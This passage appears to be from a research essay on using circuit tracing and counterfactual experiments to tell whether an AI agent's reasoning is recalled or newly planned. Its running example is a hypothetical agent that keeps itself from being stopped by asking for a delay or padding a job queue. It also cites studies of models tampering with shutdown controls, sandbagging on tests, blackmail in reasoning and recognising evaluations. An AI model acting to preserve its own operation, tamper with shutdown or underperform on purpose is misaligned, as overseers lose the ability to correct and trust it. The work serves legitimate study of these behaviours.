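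Model A's training data contained thousands of stories with this plot. In one, a ship's computer learns from a fuel ledger that it will lose power before the voyage ends, and sets a simpler autopilot to bring the ship in. In another, a night porter sees in the wage book that his job ends on Friday and arranges for a neighbour to finish his rounds. The clues and times differ, so memorising one story would hardly help the model predict the next. Training therefore taught model A the plot as a series of steps with slots for the details, and its command follows those steps with new facts in the slots.

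Model B's training data contained no such story. The model learned from bookkeeping guides that a service stops when its budget runs out, from project plans to compare a finishing time with a deadline, and from server manuals to schedule jobs. No document put these steps together, so the model's command is a new combination of known steps.

The same weights can come from different documents because training adds up many small changes. In its simplest form,

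$$\theta_T = \theta_0 - \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_t, \theta_{t-1}),$$

where $z_t$ is the document at step $t$ and $\eta$ sets the size of each change. The finished network keeps only the total. Suppose the connection from "out of computing time" to "unfinished copy" grows from 0 to 0.6. In model A, six stories might each have added 0.1. In model B, three bookkeeping guides and three project plans might have done so. The graph shows 0.6 in both cases. Real networks would not match this neatly, but A and B only have to match in the features and edges that matter for this prompt.

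### What a graph leaves out

Researchers who study training broadly agree that tracing describes the finished network. In *The Parable of the Prinia’s Egg*, Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop, calls interventions on a trained model "instance-level" because they concern what the model does with a given input. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Position* that most interpretability research identifies a model's computations without explaining why they developed.

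The texts that researchers use to label a feature show what activates it in the trained model, not where the model learned it. Even if the "unfinished copy" feature were most active on stories about doomed machines, the model might not have learned it from them, because the texts need not come from its training data. Lindsey and colleagues took the examples they display from open-source datasets, regardless of what Haiku had trained on.

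Some claims about a model can be supported without knowing its history. In The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism*, Saphra accepts that studying a finished model can show that certain neurons respond to a certain property, much as ancient people could tell that eyes see. She compares other claims to the old European belief that a bird feeding a cuckoo chick was being a gracious host. Watching the nest more closely would not have corrected that belief, because people needed to know how the cuckoo's behaviour had evolved.

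Without using any record of the model's training, the Dallas experiments explain a good deal about why Haiku answers "Austin". Saphra therefore seems to overstate the point when saying, in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), that without knowing a model's origins "you don't understand why anything works". But the experiments can't show whether anyone had put the same steps together before.

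Whether a story was in the training data is a separate question from whether it affected the weights. If the story was there but had no real effect, the agent's argument would not be new relative to its data, even though the model had put it together without that story's help. Biderman and colleagues point out a similar ambiguity in data attribution, where asking what would change if developers reshuffled the data and trained again differs from asking how each document affected one particular run. The answers can differ because documents that come later in training have more influence, and the graph does not provide either answer.

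### The same mechanism from different data

The least certain premise is that different histories can produce the same computation. The closest experimental evidence concerns *induction heads*, attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head raises the probability of "B".

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated which training samples helped to form these heads. They adapted influence functions by restricting the calculation to the head's own parameters $\theta_h$ and replacing the usual test of the output with a measure $f_h$ of how well the head does its job:

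$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_h}\mathcal{L}(z)^\top\, \hat{H}_{\theta_h}^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_h} f_h .$$

They then retrained small Pythia models (14 to 160 million parameters) after removing or duplicating high-influence samples, up to 10% of the total. Removing these samples delayed or weakened the heads' development and duplicating them sped it up, while doing the same to random samples had little effect. Yet in both cases the heads eventually did the same job about equally well, despite the different training data.

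This result concerns one simple component, and the runs shared most of their training data. Comparable scores also don't show that two heads work identically. The agent's argument has several steps, so A and B could diverge in more places. It therefore remains a conjecture that two real agents with such different histories would have indistinguishable graphs. The argument requires only that this be possible, but how much it matters in practice depends on how close real models come to having indistinguishable graphs.

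### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that can hold a sensible conversation for an hour. Its programmers have written down every hour-long conversation in which one side's replies make sense. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with exactly that sentence, picks one at random and types the next line. After each reply, it searches again for conversations that match everything typed so far. The machine converses like a person, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it. Tracing that processing can rule out this kind of exact lookup.

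A database agent built this way would have one entry for the log in which the copy ends at 18:00, another for 16:30, and so on. It would request a delay only when one was needed, and it would pass any test in which an operator changed the times. But tracing would find only a search for matching text, and the request would not depend on any representation of an unfinished copy.

Tracing can therefore show that a model used relevant intermediate steps to reach a correct answer. It did so for the Dallas prompt, where changing the model's internal representation of the state changed the capital it named. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such findings make it increasingly untenable to view language models as approximations of Block's machine.

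Nobody could build the full machine. Block considers a rough figure of $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences and a test of 100 sentences, which gives

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his argument only needs the machine to be logically possible. He also suggests a smaller hybrid, with a limited table and a bag of conversational tricks, and something like that is a more realistic worry about language models. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, treat Block's machine as a null hypothesis for researchers to refute. They note that neural networks can memorise the answers to millions of examples with random labels, where there is no rule to learn.

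Behaviour can also expose some lookup tables. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and has no answer for 13 × 12. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. Even if that is right about the complete machine, an operator can try only a limited number of logs, and a much smaller table might cover all of them.

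If Block's machine makes a clever pun, he credits the programmer who thought of it. But he says the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, because its processing would be equally elementary. The two machines would have identical traces, but the programmer had already thought of the first machine's pun, while the accidental machine's pun could be entirely new. Block's point is about intelligence, but his example also shows that identical processing can produce replies that differ in novelty.

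### Objections

If the "unfinished" feature in the agent's graph also responds to half-built bridges and half-baked bread, the agent seems to have assembled its argument from general-purpose parts. Models do have such parts. Hanna and Ameisen found that the features a model uses to plan a word appear simply to represent that word, whether or not the model is planning. On a Spanish task where the model had to choose "el" or "la", these features responded to the English word for the planned noun, although English nouns have no gender. The samples that helped form induction heads included XML, LaTeX and strings of repeated nonsense, so a useful part can also come from text unrelated to its later use.

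But a familiar story can use general features too, just as a cliché uses ordinary words. Model A's "unfinished" feature might respond to bread just as model B's does. Model A learned how to combine these features from the stories it was trained on, but the graph shows only how they combine, not whether that combination was in the training data. Finding only general features still makes assembly somewhat more likely, because a feature that responded only to stories about machines facing replacement would point towards a schema.

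Successful swaps, such as the one that changed "Austin" to "Sacramento", are evidence against recall of a fixed text, but not against recall of a schema, which has slots whose contents can change. Model A learned from thousands of different clues and times, so it should handle a new one as well as model B. A swap beyond anything A's stories could accommodate would be more informative, just as 13 × 12 is a better test of someone who has memorized the multiplication table only up to 12 × 12. To choose such a swap, researchers would need to know what A's training data covered.

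The most serious objection is that A and B might always differ somewhere inside, so that the two-model case could never arise in practice. Biderman and colleagues cite studies in which changing only the random seed produced models with different internal mechanisms, and others in which the mix of training data determined whether models learned general rules or surface shortcuts. If every training history left a recognisable mark on the weights, a complete enough analysis of them might reveal that history.

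Different random seeds also produce differences between models, so a difference between A and B might have nothing to do with the stories. Researchers would have to train models on known data and compare them to learn which features of a graph go with which training histories. They could then infer a model's history from its graph, much as scientists infer past droughts from tree rings after checking the rings against weather records. The graph would still not show the history by itself, because the inference would also depend on the comparison.

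These three objections are good reasons to think that a traced computation can help show that reasoning is new, but cannot do so *alone*. Researchers could combine tracing with data attribution, which Barez and colleagues survey alongside it. A traced mechanism might suggest where a behaviour came from, and data attribution or a search of the training data could then test this. Chen and colleagues' method starts from a known component. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) instead fits a readable rule that predicts a model's behaviour from its features, then estimates how individual training examples changed that rule, so it can be used when nobody has found a circuit. Methods like these might trace the link between "unfinished copy" and "hand over the work" back to the stories in model A and to scattered manuals in model B.

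The argument also applies to people, who reason with patterns they have learned. A complete recording of a mathematician's brain during a proof would not show whether someone had already published the proof, so mathematicians search the literature to find out. This would be a problem only if the argument concluded that using learned patterns isn't reasoning, and it doesn't. Millière and Buckner note that many empiricist philosophers, including Hume, have thought that flexible copying of abstract patterns from experience could be the basis of creativity and rational decisions. On that view, models A and B both reason, but only B's argument is new.

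### A worked example with invented probabilities

Bayes' rule shows how much a traced step should change researchers' minds about the agent's original request for a delay. If $E$ is the evidence and $H$ is one of several explanations,

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{\sum_{H'} P(E \mid H')\,P(H')} .$$

Suppose researchers find a feature for the unfinished copy and confirm that the request depends on it. The probabilities below are invented and rest on the simplifying assumption that only one explanation can be true.

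| Explanation | Before tracing | Chance of finding the step | After finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored text | 20% | 5% | 2% |
| Schema | 40% | 70% | 57% |
| Reinforced habit | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| Outcome planning | 20% | 80% | 33% |

Stored text and outcome planning start out equally likely, but afterwards planning is 16 times as likely. The schema is at first twice as likely as planning and afterwards still 1.75 times as likely. Planning rises from 20% to 33% mainly because stored text and habit become less likely, so the increase should not be read as evidence for planning over a schema.

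The result depends heavily on what schemas contain. If most schemas were crude and the chance of finding the step under a schema were only 30%, the probability of planning would end at 48% and that of a schema at 36%. Researchers would need to know how often schemas of this kind include a comparison of times, and they can't learn that from one graph.

The graph is equally likely under model A's history and model B's. If researchers had one of the two models and began with even odds on which it was, the odds would still be even after they saw the graph. A search of the training data could change those odds. If a search would miss A's stories 10% of the time and would always find nothing for B, then finding nothing would make B ten times as likely as A.

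### When researchers find no plan

The invented numbers also show what follows if researchers look for the step and don't find it. The chances in the first table apply only if the tools always work. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on a quarter of prompts, which isn't a detection rate but can stand in for one here. If the tools work on a quarter of prompts, each chance of finding the step is a quarter as large, so the chance under outcome planning falls from 80% to 20%.

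| Explanation | Before tracing | Nothing found, tools always work | Nothing found, tools work a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored text | 20% | 37% | 23% |
| Schema | 40% | 24% | 38% |
| Reinforced habit | 20% | 31% | 22% |
| Outcome planning | 20% | 8% | 18% |

The null result would be strong evidence against planning if the tools were perfect, but with the weaker tools it is barely evidence at all. A positive finding would be equally strong evidence with either set of tools, because weaker tools reduce the chance of a positive finding by the same factor under each hypothesis, and Bayes' rule depends only on the ratios of those chances. Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies "existence proofs", meaning that they show a mechanism operating in certain contexts. A failed search doesn't prove that a mechanism is absent, since the transcoder may lack the feature or the comparison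 may take place in attention.

A null result is stronger evidence when the same tools have found the same kind of thing elsewhere. Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning in Qwen's couplets, but their methods did detect planning for "an accountant" in the same models. This makes a failure of the tools a less likely explanation, though they could still miss features for a longer plan. For the database agent, researchers could first check that they can find the "unfinished copy" feature when the agent writes a progress report.

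Even a reliable null result wouldn't establish recall, because an agent could apply a general rule about deadlines to two new clock times without representing what a delay would achieve. The agent would then be neither planning for an outcome nor reproducing a text. Showing recall requires separate evidence, such as a closely matching document or a request that stays the same when the facts change.

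The plan may also have existed earlier in training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied a period in which language models did worse than chance on a task where copying a repeated name gives the wrong answer. The models had already learned to copy the name, but the mechanism that later suppresses this was still weak. When the researchers gave an early model the mature suppressor's parameters, its behaviour moved partway towards the mature model's. The paper warns that researchers who examine only the finished model may miss part of how its behaviour developed.

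The database agent might likewise have first asked for more time because it worked out that this would let it finish, and then been rewarded for asking so often that the request became a habit. A graph of the finished model would correctly show a direct path from "interruption" to "ask for more time". In The Gradient, Saphra advises repeating an analysis on checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. If the request depended on the "unfinished copy" feature in an early checkpoint but no longer does, the habit probably started as a plan.

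## Experiments that would separate the explanations

The 17:00 notice is a poor test because stored text, a schema, a habit and a plan can all produce the same polite request for more time. A better experiment would put the database agent in a situation where asking for more time achieves nothing and it has to work out the useful action.

### An invented rule for staying on

Suppose the server handles the items in its job queue in pairs. At 17:00 it counts them, and if the number is odd, it stops the agent to free up memory. The queue holds seven items. The copy won't finish until 18:00, the copying tool can't resume after a stop, and the operator won't read messages until morning. The agent's permitted commands include adding one blank item to the queue, which would let the copy finish.

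A second rule reverses the first. The opening item is a header that doesn't belong to any pair, so the agent keeps running only while the number is odd. Researchers would test each rule with both queue lengths.

| | Seven items | Eight items |
|---|---|---|
| Items in pairs | Add one | Leave the queue alone |
| Header, then pairs | Leave the queue alone | Add one |

Let $q$ be the number of items, and let $r$ be 0 under the first rule and 1 under the second. The agent should add an item exactly when $q + r$ is odd. An agent that always adds an item, or that uses the count or the rule alone, will be right only half the time.

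This is a *counterfactual task*, which keeps the task the same but changes a rule of the world around it. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) writes the two cases as $h(f, w^{\text{default}}, x)$ and $h(f, w^{\text{cf}}, x)$, where $f$ is the task, $x$ the input and $w$ the world. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), models did substantially worse under the changed rules, though usually better than chance. The models tested are now old, but the study also checked separately whether a model had understood the changed rule, and that check is still worth copying. If the database agent can't say whether it will be running at 17:30, we can't infer from its failure to add an item whether it plans.

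The check should use a question about a particular queue, because repeating a rule is easier than applying it. *MatheMagic* (2025) cites findings that models infer invented rules surprisingly well but struggle to apply them. It also generates its own rules from random seeds at test time, which makes them hard to memorise.

Keeping a fixed rule out of the training data takes more care. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) describes a search of several large text collections for pieces of its invented rules, and reports that ChatGPT appeared to recall fragments of at least one rule weeks after it was tried there. Pilot runs of the queue experiment should therefore use a model on the experimenters' own machines.

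If a test uses an invented rule, the model can't succeed by recalling a memorised passage, but it could still be applying a very broad schema. Success would therefore show at most that the model combined known steps in a new way.

### Changing what may stop

In the next set of versions, the agent only supervises while another program does the copying or a technician does it by hand. The queue determines whether the program's run or the technician's shift continues past 17:00. The copy needs the program or the technician until 18:00, just as it needed the agent in the earlier versions.

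An agent that cares only about the copy should add an item equally often in all three versions. A story about a machine that fears being switched off fits the first version best. Like the role-swap study, this comparison isolates the effect of telling a model that it is the one under threat, but here the model also has a task to finish.

All the versions should come from one template. *MemoReason* (2026), which compares reasoning about real and fictitious facts, notes that rewriting a passage can move the evidence or change the steps needed to reach the answer, so it fills the same annotated templates with both kinds of fact. Davaripour adds control scenarios in which nothing shuts down and a final test on families of scenarios not used to train the method.

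### When staying on no longer helps

The third change removes the reason for staying on, because either a successor can resume the copy where it stopped or the operator has cancelled the migration.

Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, gives a condition that makes the prediction exact. Take two states of the world, $s$ and $s'$, that differ only in whether the agent is running. An agent values running solely for what it contributes to the goal if

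$$U(s) - U(s') = G(s) - G(s'),$$

where $U$ is how much the agent values a state and $G$ is how well that state achieves the goal. Count a complete copy that somebody needs as 1 and anything else as 0. In the original version, the right-hand side is 1 − 0 = 1. With a successor it is 1 − 1 = 0, and after the cancellation it is 0 − 0 = 0. An agent that meets Mao's condition then has no reason to touch the queue.

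The closest existing experiment is in *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), which gave ten models seven realistic computer tasks, such as finishing an analysis before a virtual machine shuts down. Each task had an official route and a shortcut, such as tampering with the shutdown controls. Two variants permitted the shortcut and differed in whether it helped with the task. Models took the shortcut in about 8% of runs when it helped and under 1% when it didn't.

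Blocking the official route had a larger effect, raising use of a forbidden shortcut from 4 of 210 runs to 37 of 210. This result is easier to explain by habit, because models usually tried the official route first, and a habit of trying the next available tool after a failure would produce the same pattern. Telling models that the task was critical made no difference, and adding language about their existence made almost none. This is some evidence against a survival motive as the main cause, at least in these tasks. But two Gemini models produced about two-thirds of the cases, so the averages are weak evidence about most of the other models.

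*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) shows why experiments need to vary the goal separately from the danger. Agents in a simulated world had to reach a treasure, and some of them turned back at a zone of poison. When the route was safe, nearly all the models went straight to the treasure. The paper concludes that some models have genuine survival instincts. But an agent that dies on the way also fails to reach the treasure, so making the route safe removes the threat to both the task and the agent.

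Two rules, two queue lengths, three things that may stop and three situations for the goal make 36 versions.

### Tracing back from the action

Before running any of them, researchers should write down what they expect to find inside the model. Barez and colleagues report growing calls for interpretability claims that someone could prove wrong, and a prediction made afterwards can't fail. If the agent is planning, its activations should represent:

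- the goal, that somebody needs the complete copy;
- its own running until 18:00 as a condition for completing the copy;
- the consequence of adding an item, that none will be left over and the agent will keep running.

An ordinary attribution graph starts from a single word, but the agent can add an item with any of several commands. Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting instead from a direction in the activations that represents the action. They mention training a probe or taking a difference between averages to find this direction, and add that few researchers have tried this.

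To take the difference, researchers would record the activation $h$ at one layer, just before the agent writes its command, and average it over each group of runs:

$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{add}} - \bar{h}_{\text{leave}}, \qquad \hat{d} = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}.$$

The graph's starting point is then the score $\hat{d}^\top h$ instead of the score for a token. With attention and normalisation frozen, the score is a sum,

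$$\hat{d}^\top h = \sum_s a_s\,(\hat{d}^\top u_s) + \text{contributions from token codes and error nodes},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of feature $s$ and $u_s$ is what each unit of it adds directly to $h$. The rest of the graph works as before.

The direction could easily represent something other than the decision to add an item. Using equal numbers of runs from the four cells of the first table cancels the count and the rule out of the averages, and changing the command's name between logs keeps the direction from representing one word. But a capable agent adds an item exactly when one is left over, so the direction might represent the leftover item. To tell these apart, researchers could include logs in which an item is left over but the operator has forbidden any change to the queue.

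Davaripour's method avoids some of these problems by calculating the direction from the scores for the two answers. He averaged it over both answer orders, so the effects of the letters A and B should largely cancel. Yet his direction reversed very few choices, and a graph that starts from such a weak direction would explain little. Whichever method they use, researchers should first check on new logs that steering along the direction makes the agent add an item.

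Researchers would then swap the three representations one at a time. Patching in the goal from a log where the migration was cancelled should stop the agent from adding an item. Patching in the representation of whether the agent needs to keep running, taken from a log where it has a successor, should do the same. The predicted consequence would be swapped with one from a log with the other rule. Each swap should also work in reverse. For example, restoring the goal in the cancelled version should make the agent start adding items, which general damage could hardly explain.

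Changing a single attention head would be risky here, because a head that carries the invented rule in one log may not carry it in the next. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites evidence that heads which favour the prompt and heads which favour memorised knowledge can switch roles when the conflict between the prompt and that knowledge changes slightly.

### Changing the training

Researchers would next repeat the experiment on models trained with and without text about AI shutdown, as in the earlier pretraining study. They would also vary whether later training rewarded finishing tasks, because removing the shutdown text wouldn't remove a habit learned from those rewards. All the models would have to pass the comprehension check. Otherwise, researchers might mistake a model that didn't understand the queue for one that had lost a schema.

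A model that learned its argument from a known source could show whether the experiment works. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to treat their own operation as worth preserving. When shutdown comes up, these models argue from concrete losses, such as accumulated context and unfinished work. In 36 test scenarios, another model questioned them for up to eight turns.

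In the queue experiment, such a model might keep adding items even when a successor can finish the copy. If the model's results matched those of an agent that plans only for the copy, the experiment would not separate the explanations. The fine-tuning may also have given the model a new goal of staying on, which it could then plan for.

### What each explanation predicts

The table assumes that only one explanation applies at a time. "No change" means the agent responds as it did under the invented rule when an item was needed.

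| Condition | Stored text | Schema | Reinforced habit | Outcome planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 17:00 notice | Asks for a delay | Asks for a delay | Asks for a delay | Asks for a delay |
| Invented rule, item needed | No useful action | Asks for a delay; a richer schema may lead it to add an item | Asks for a delay | Adds an item |
| Invented rule, no item needed | No change | No change, unless the schema uses the rule | No change while the cue remains | Leaves the queue alone |
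| Another program or a technician may stop | No change | Weaker if the schema is about machines, unchanged if it is about deadlines | No change if the cue is any interruption | Adds an item when needed |
| A successor can resume | No change | No change, unless the schema includes the reason for staying on | No change | Leaves the queue alone |
| Migration cancelled | No change | No change, unless the schema includes the goal | No change while the cue remains | Leaves the queue alone |
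| Goal, need to run or consequence swapped inside the model | No change | Follows only the parts that the schema uses | No change | Follows every swap |
| No training text about AI shutdown | Disappears if that text was the source | Weaker if the schema is about machines | No change | No change |
| No reward for finishing tasks | No change | No change | Weaker or absent | No change if it still has the goal |

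A schema that used the rule, the need to keep running, and the goal would match outcome planning in nearly every row. The two would then no longer be competing explanations, because an agent whose choice depends on how the action would affect its goal is planning by definition, even if it learned to do so from stories.

### A mixed result

Real results would rarely match a single column. Suppose researchers run 200 trials of each version below, always with an item left over, and count how often the agent adds one. The numbers in this example are invented.

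| | Copy needs it to keep running | Successor can resume |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may stop | 70% | 30% |
| Another program may stop | 52% | 12% |

When no item is needed, the agent adds one in only 6% of runs, so it is using both the rule and the count. Neither stored text nor a simple habit would explain this.

The need to finish the copy raises the rate by 40 percentage points in both rows, as outcome planning predicts. But the agent also adds an item 18 points more often when the agent itself may stop, whether or not the copy depends on it. With 200 trials per version, the 95% interval for that gap is about 12 to 24 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

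Next, the researchers patch in the goal from the cancelled version, and the 70% falls to 31%. Patching in the opposite consequence lowers it to 15%, so most of what remains without the goal depends on what adding an item would do. In a model trained without text about AI shutdown, the effect of needing the copy is still about 40 points, but the gap between the agent and the other program shrinks from 18 points to 4.

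So the agent mostly plans for the copy, and it also tends to keep itself running, which it learned largely from text about AI. This tendency could be a schema that uses the rule, or a goal of staying on that the model picked up from the same text. These results don't show which.

If real agents added items as rarely as the models in *Instrumental Choices* took shortcuts, the experiment would need many more trials. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 8% to 4%, researchers would need about 550 runs of each version.

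### Confusion and suspicion

An agent might also add an item because it misread its instructions. The UK government's AI Security Institute notes more generally that a model may delete important material because of conflicting instructions or a misunderstanding. *Model Incrimination*, a study of how to distinguish harmful intent from such causes, begins each investigation by generating hypotheses about why the model acted.

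*How to design environments for understanding model motives* (Gerson and Aditya) describes a case in which confusion looked like self-preservation. A document warned models that if they scored above 50% on an arithmetic test, they would not be deployed and would have knowledge trained out of them. DeepSeek R1 scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. But the prompt also said that the developers wanted to see whether the model could be deployed, and R1 often interpreted this in its written reasoning as an instruction to do badly. Two rewrites that made the developers' wishes clearer cut the rate to 6.5% and 4.2%. For OpenAI's o3, the rate fell from 31.6% to zero.

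The queue experiment has a similar weakness, because permission to add an item could sound like a suggestion to add one. Listing the add command among a dozen other permitted commands would reduce this risk.

A strange rule may also make the agent suspect a test. Gerson and Aditya want plausible scenarios, but few real servers behave like this one. Handling items in pairs gives the rule an ordinary technical reason, though a capable model might still see the queue as a puzzle and solve it just for that.

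Models seldom write that they suspect a test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of test recognition in 11 of 1,680 transcripts, and in ten of those the model didn't take the shortcut. Their search couldn't detect unwritten suspicion, which other researchers have found in activations. Suspicion that raised or lowered every rate equally wouldn't change the differences between versions. It would be a bigger problem if one version looked more artificial than the others, so researchers should measure activity along a test-recognition direction in all 36 versions and check whether reducing it by steering changes those differences.

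### Reasoning spread over many passes

A capable agent may write several hundred words before it acts on the queue. *Global CoT Analysis* notes that circuit tracing is meant to explain the output of a single forward pass, whereas a reasoning trace involves hundreds.

Researchers could first find the sentences in a model's reasoning that most affect what follows. *Thought Anchors* (2025) does this by regenerating the reasoning from different sentences to see how the answer changes, and by masking attention to measure how one sentence affects another. Researchers could then trace the forward passes that produced the most important sentences.

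Rewriting a sentence by hand is less reliable than resampling it. In *Thought Branches*, handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had almost no effect on the model's final choice. Sentences with the same meaning that the model produced on resampling had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. To change the predicted consequence in the database agent's reasoning, researchers should therefore resample until the agent writes that an item will be left over.

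There may also be no single moment of decision. In the same study, researchers gave a model exam questions with a misleading hint, then moved increasingly long pieces of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint. As the pieces grew, the model became more likely to give the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. Researchers could also take the agent's reasoning from a log in which a successor can finish the copy and add it sentence by sentence to the original log. If the agent's choice changed just as gradually, a graph of one pass would show only part of the cause.

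### Small models and missing tools

Hanna and Ameisen report that work on circuits in open models above 8 billion parameters is still rare, and that large models lack open transcoders. Even the largest model they traced struggles with complex planning. The models that are easiest to trace may therefore fail the queue task, while the developers of the strongest models control access to those models' activations. Probes and neuron-based graphs don't need transcoders, although a probe must be trained separately for each task.

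Findings sometimes carry over between models. Hanna and Ameisen note that the circuit for questions like the Dallas one looks similar in Claude and in a small version of Gemma. But if planning develops piecemeal, as they expect, we can infer little about a large model from a small one that ignores the queue.

Researchers could run the 36 versions on large and small models and trace only the small ones. If a large model and a small one showed the same pattern of choices, the small model's graph would be a reasonable hypothesis about the large one. Someone with access to the large model's activations would still have to test that hypothesis by repeating the three swaps.
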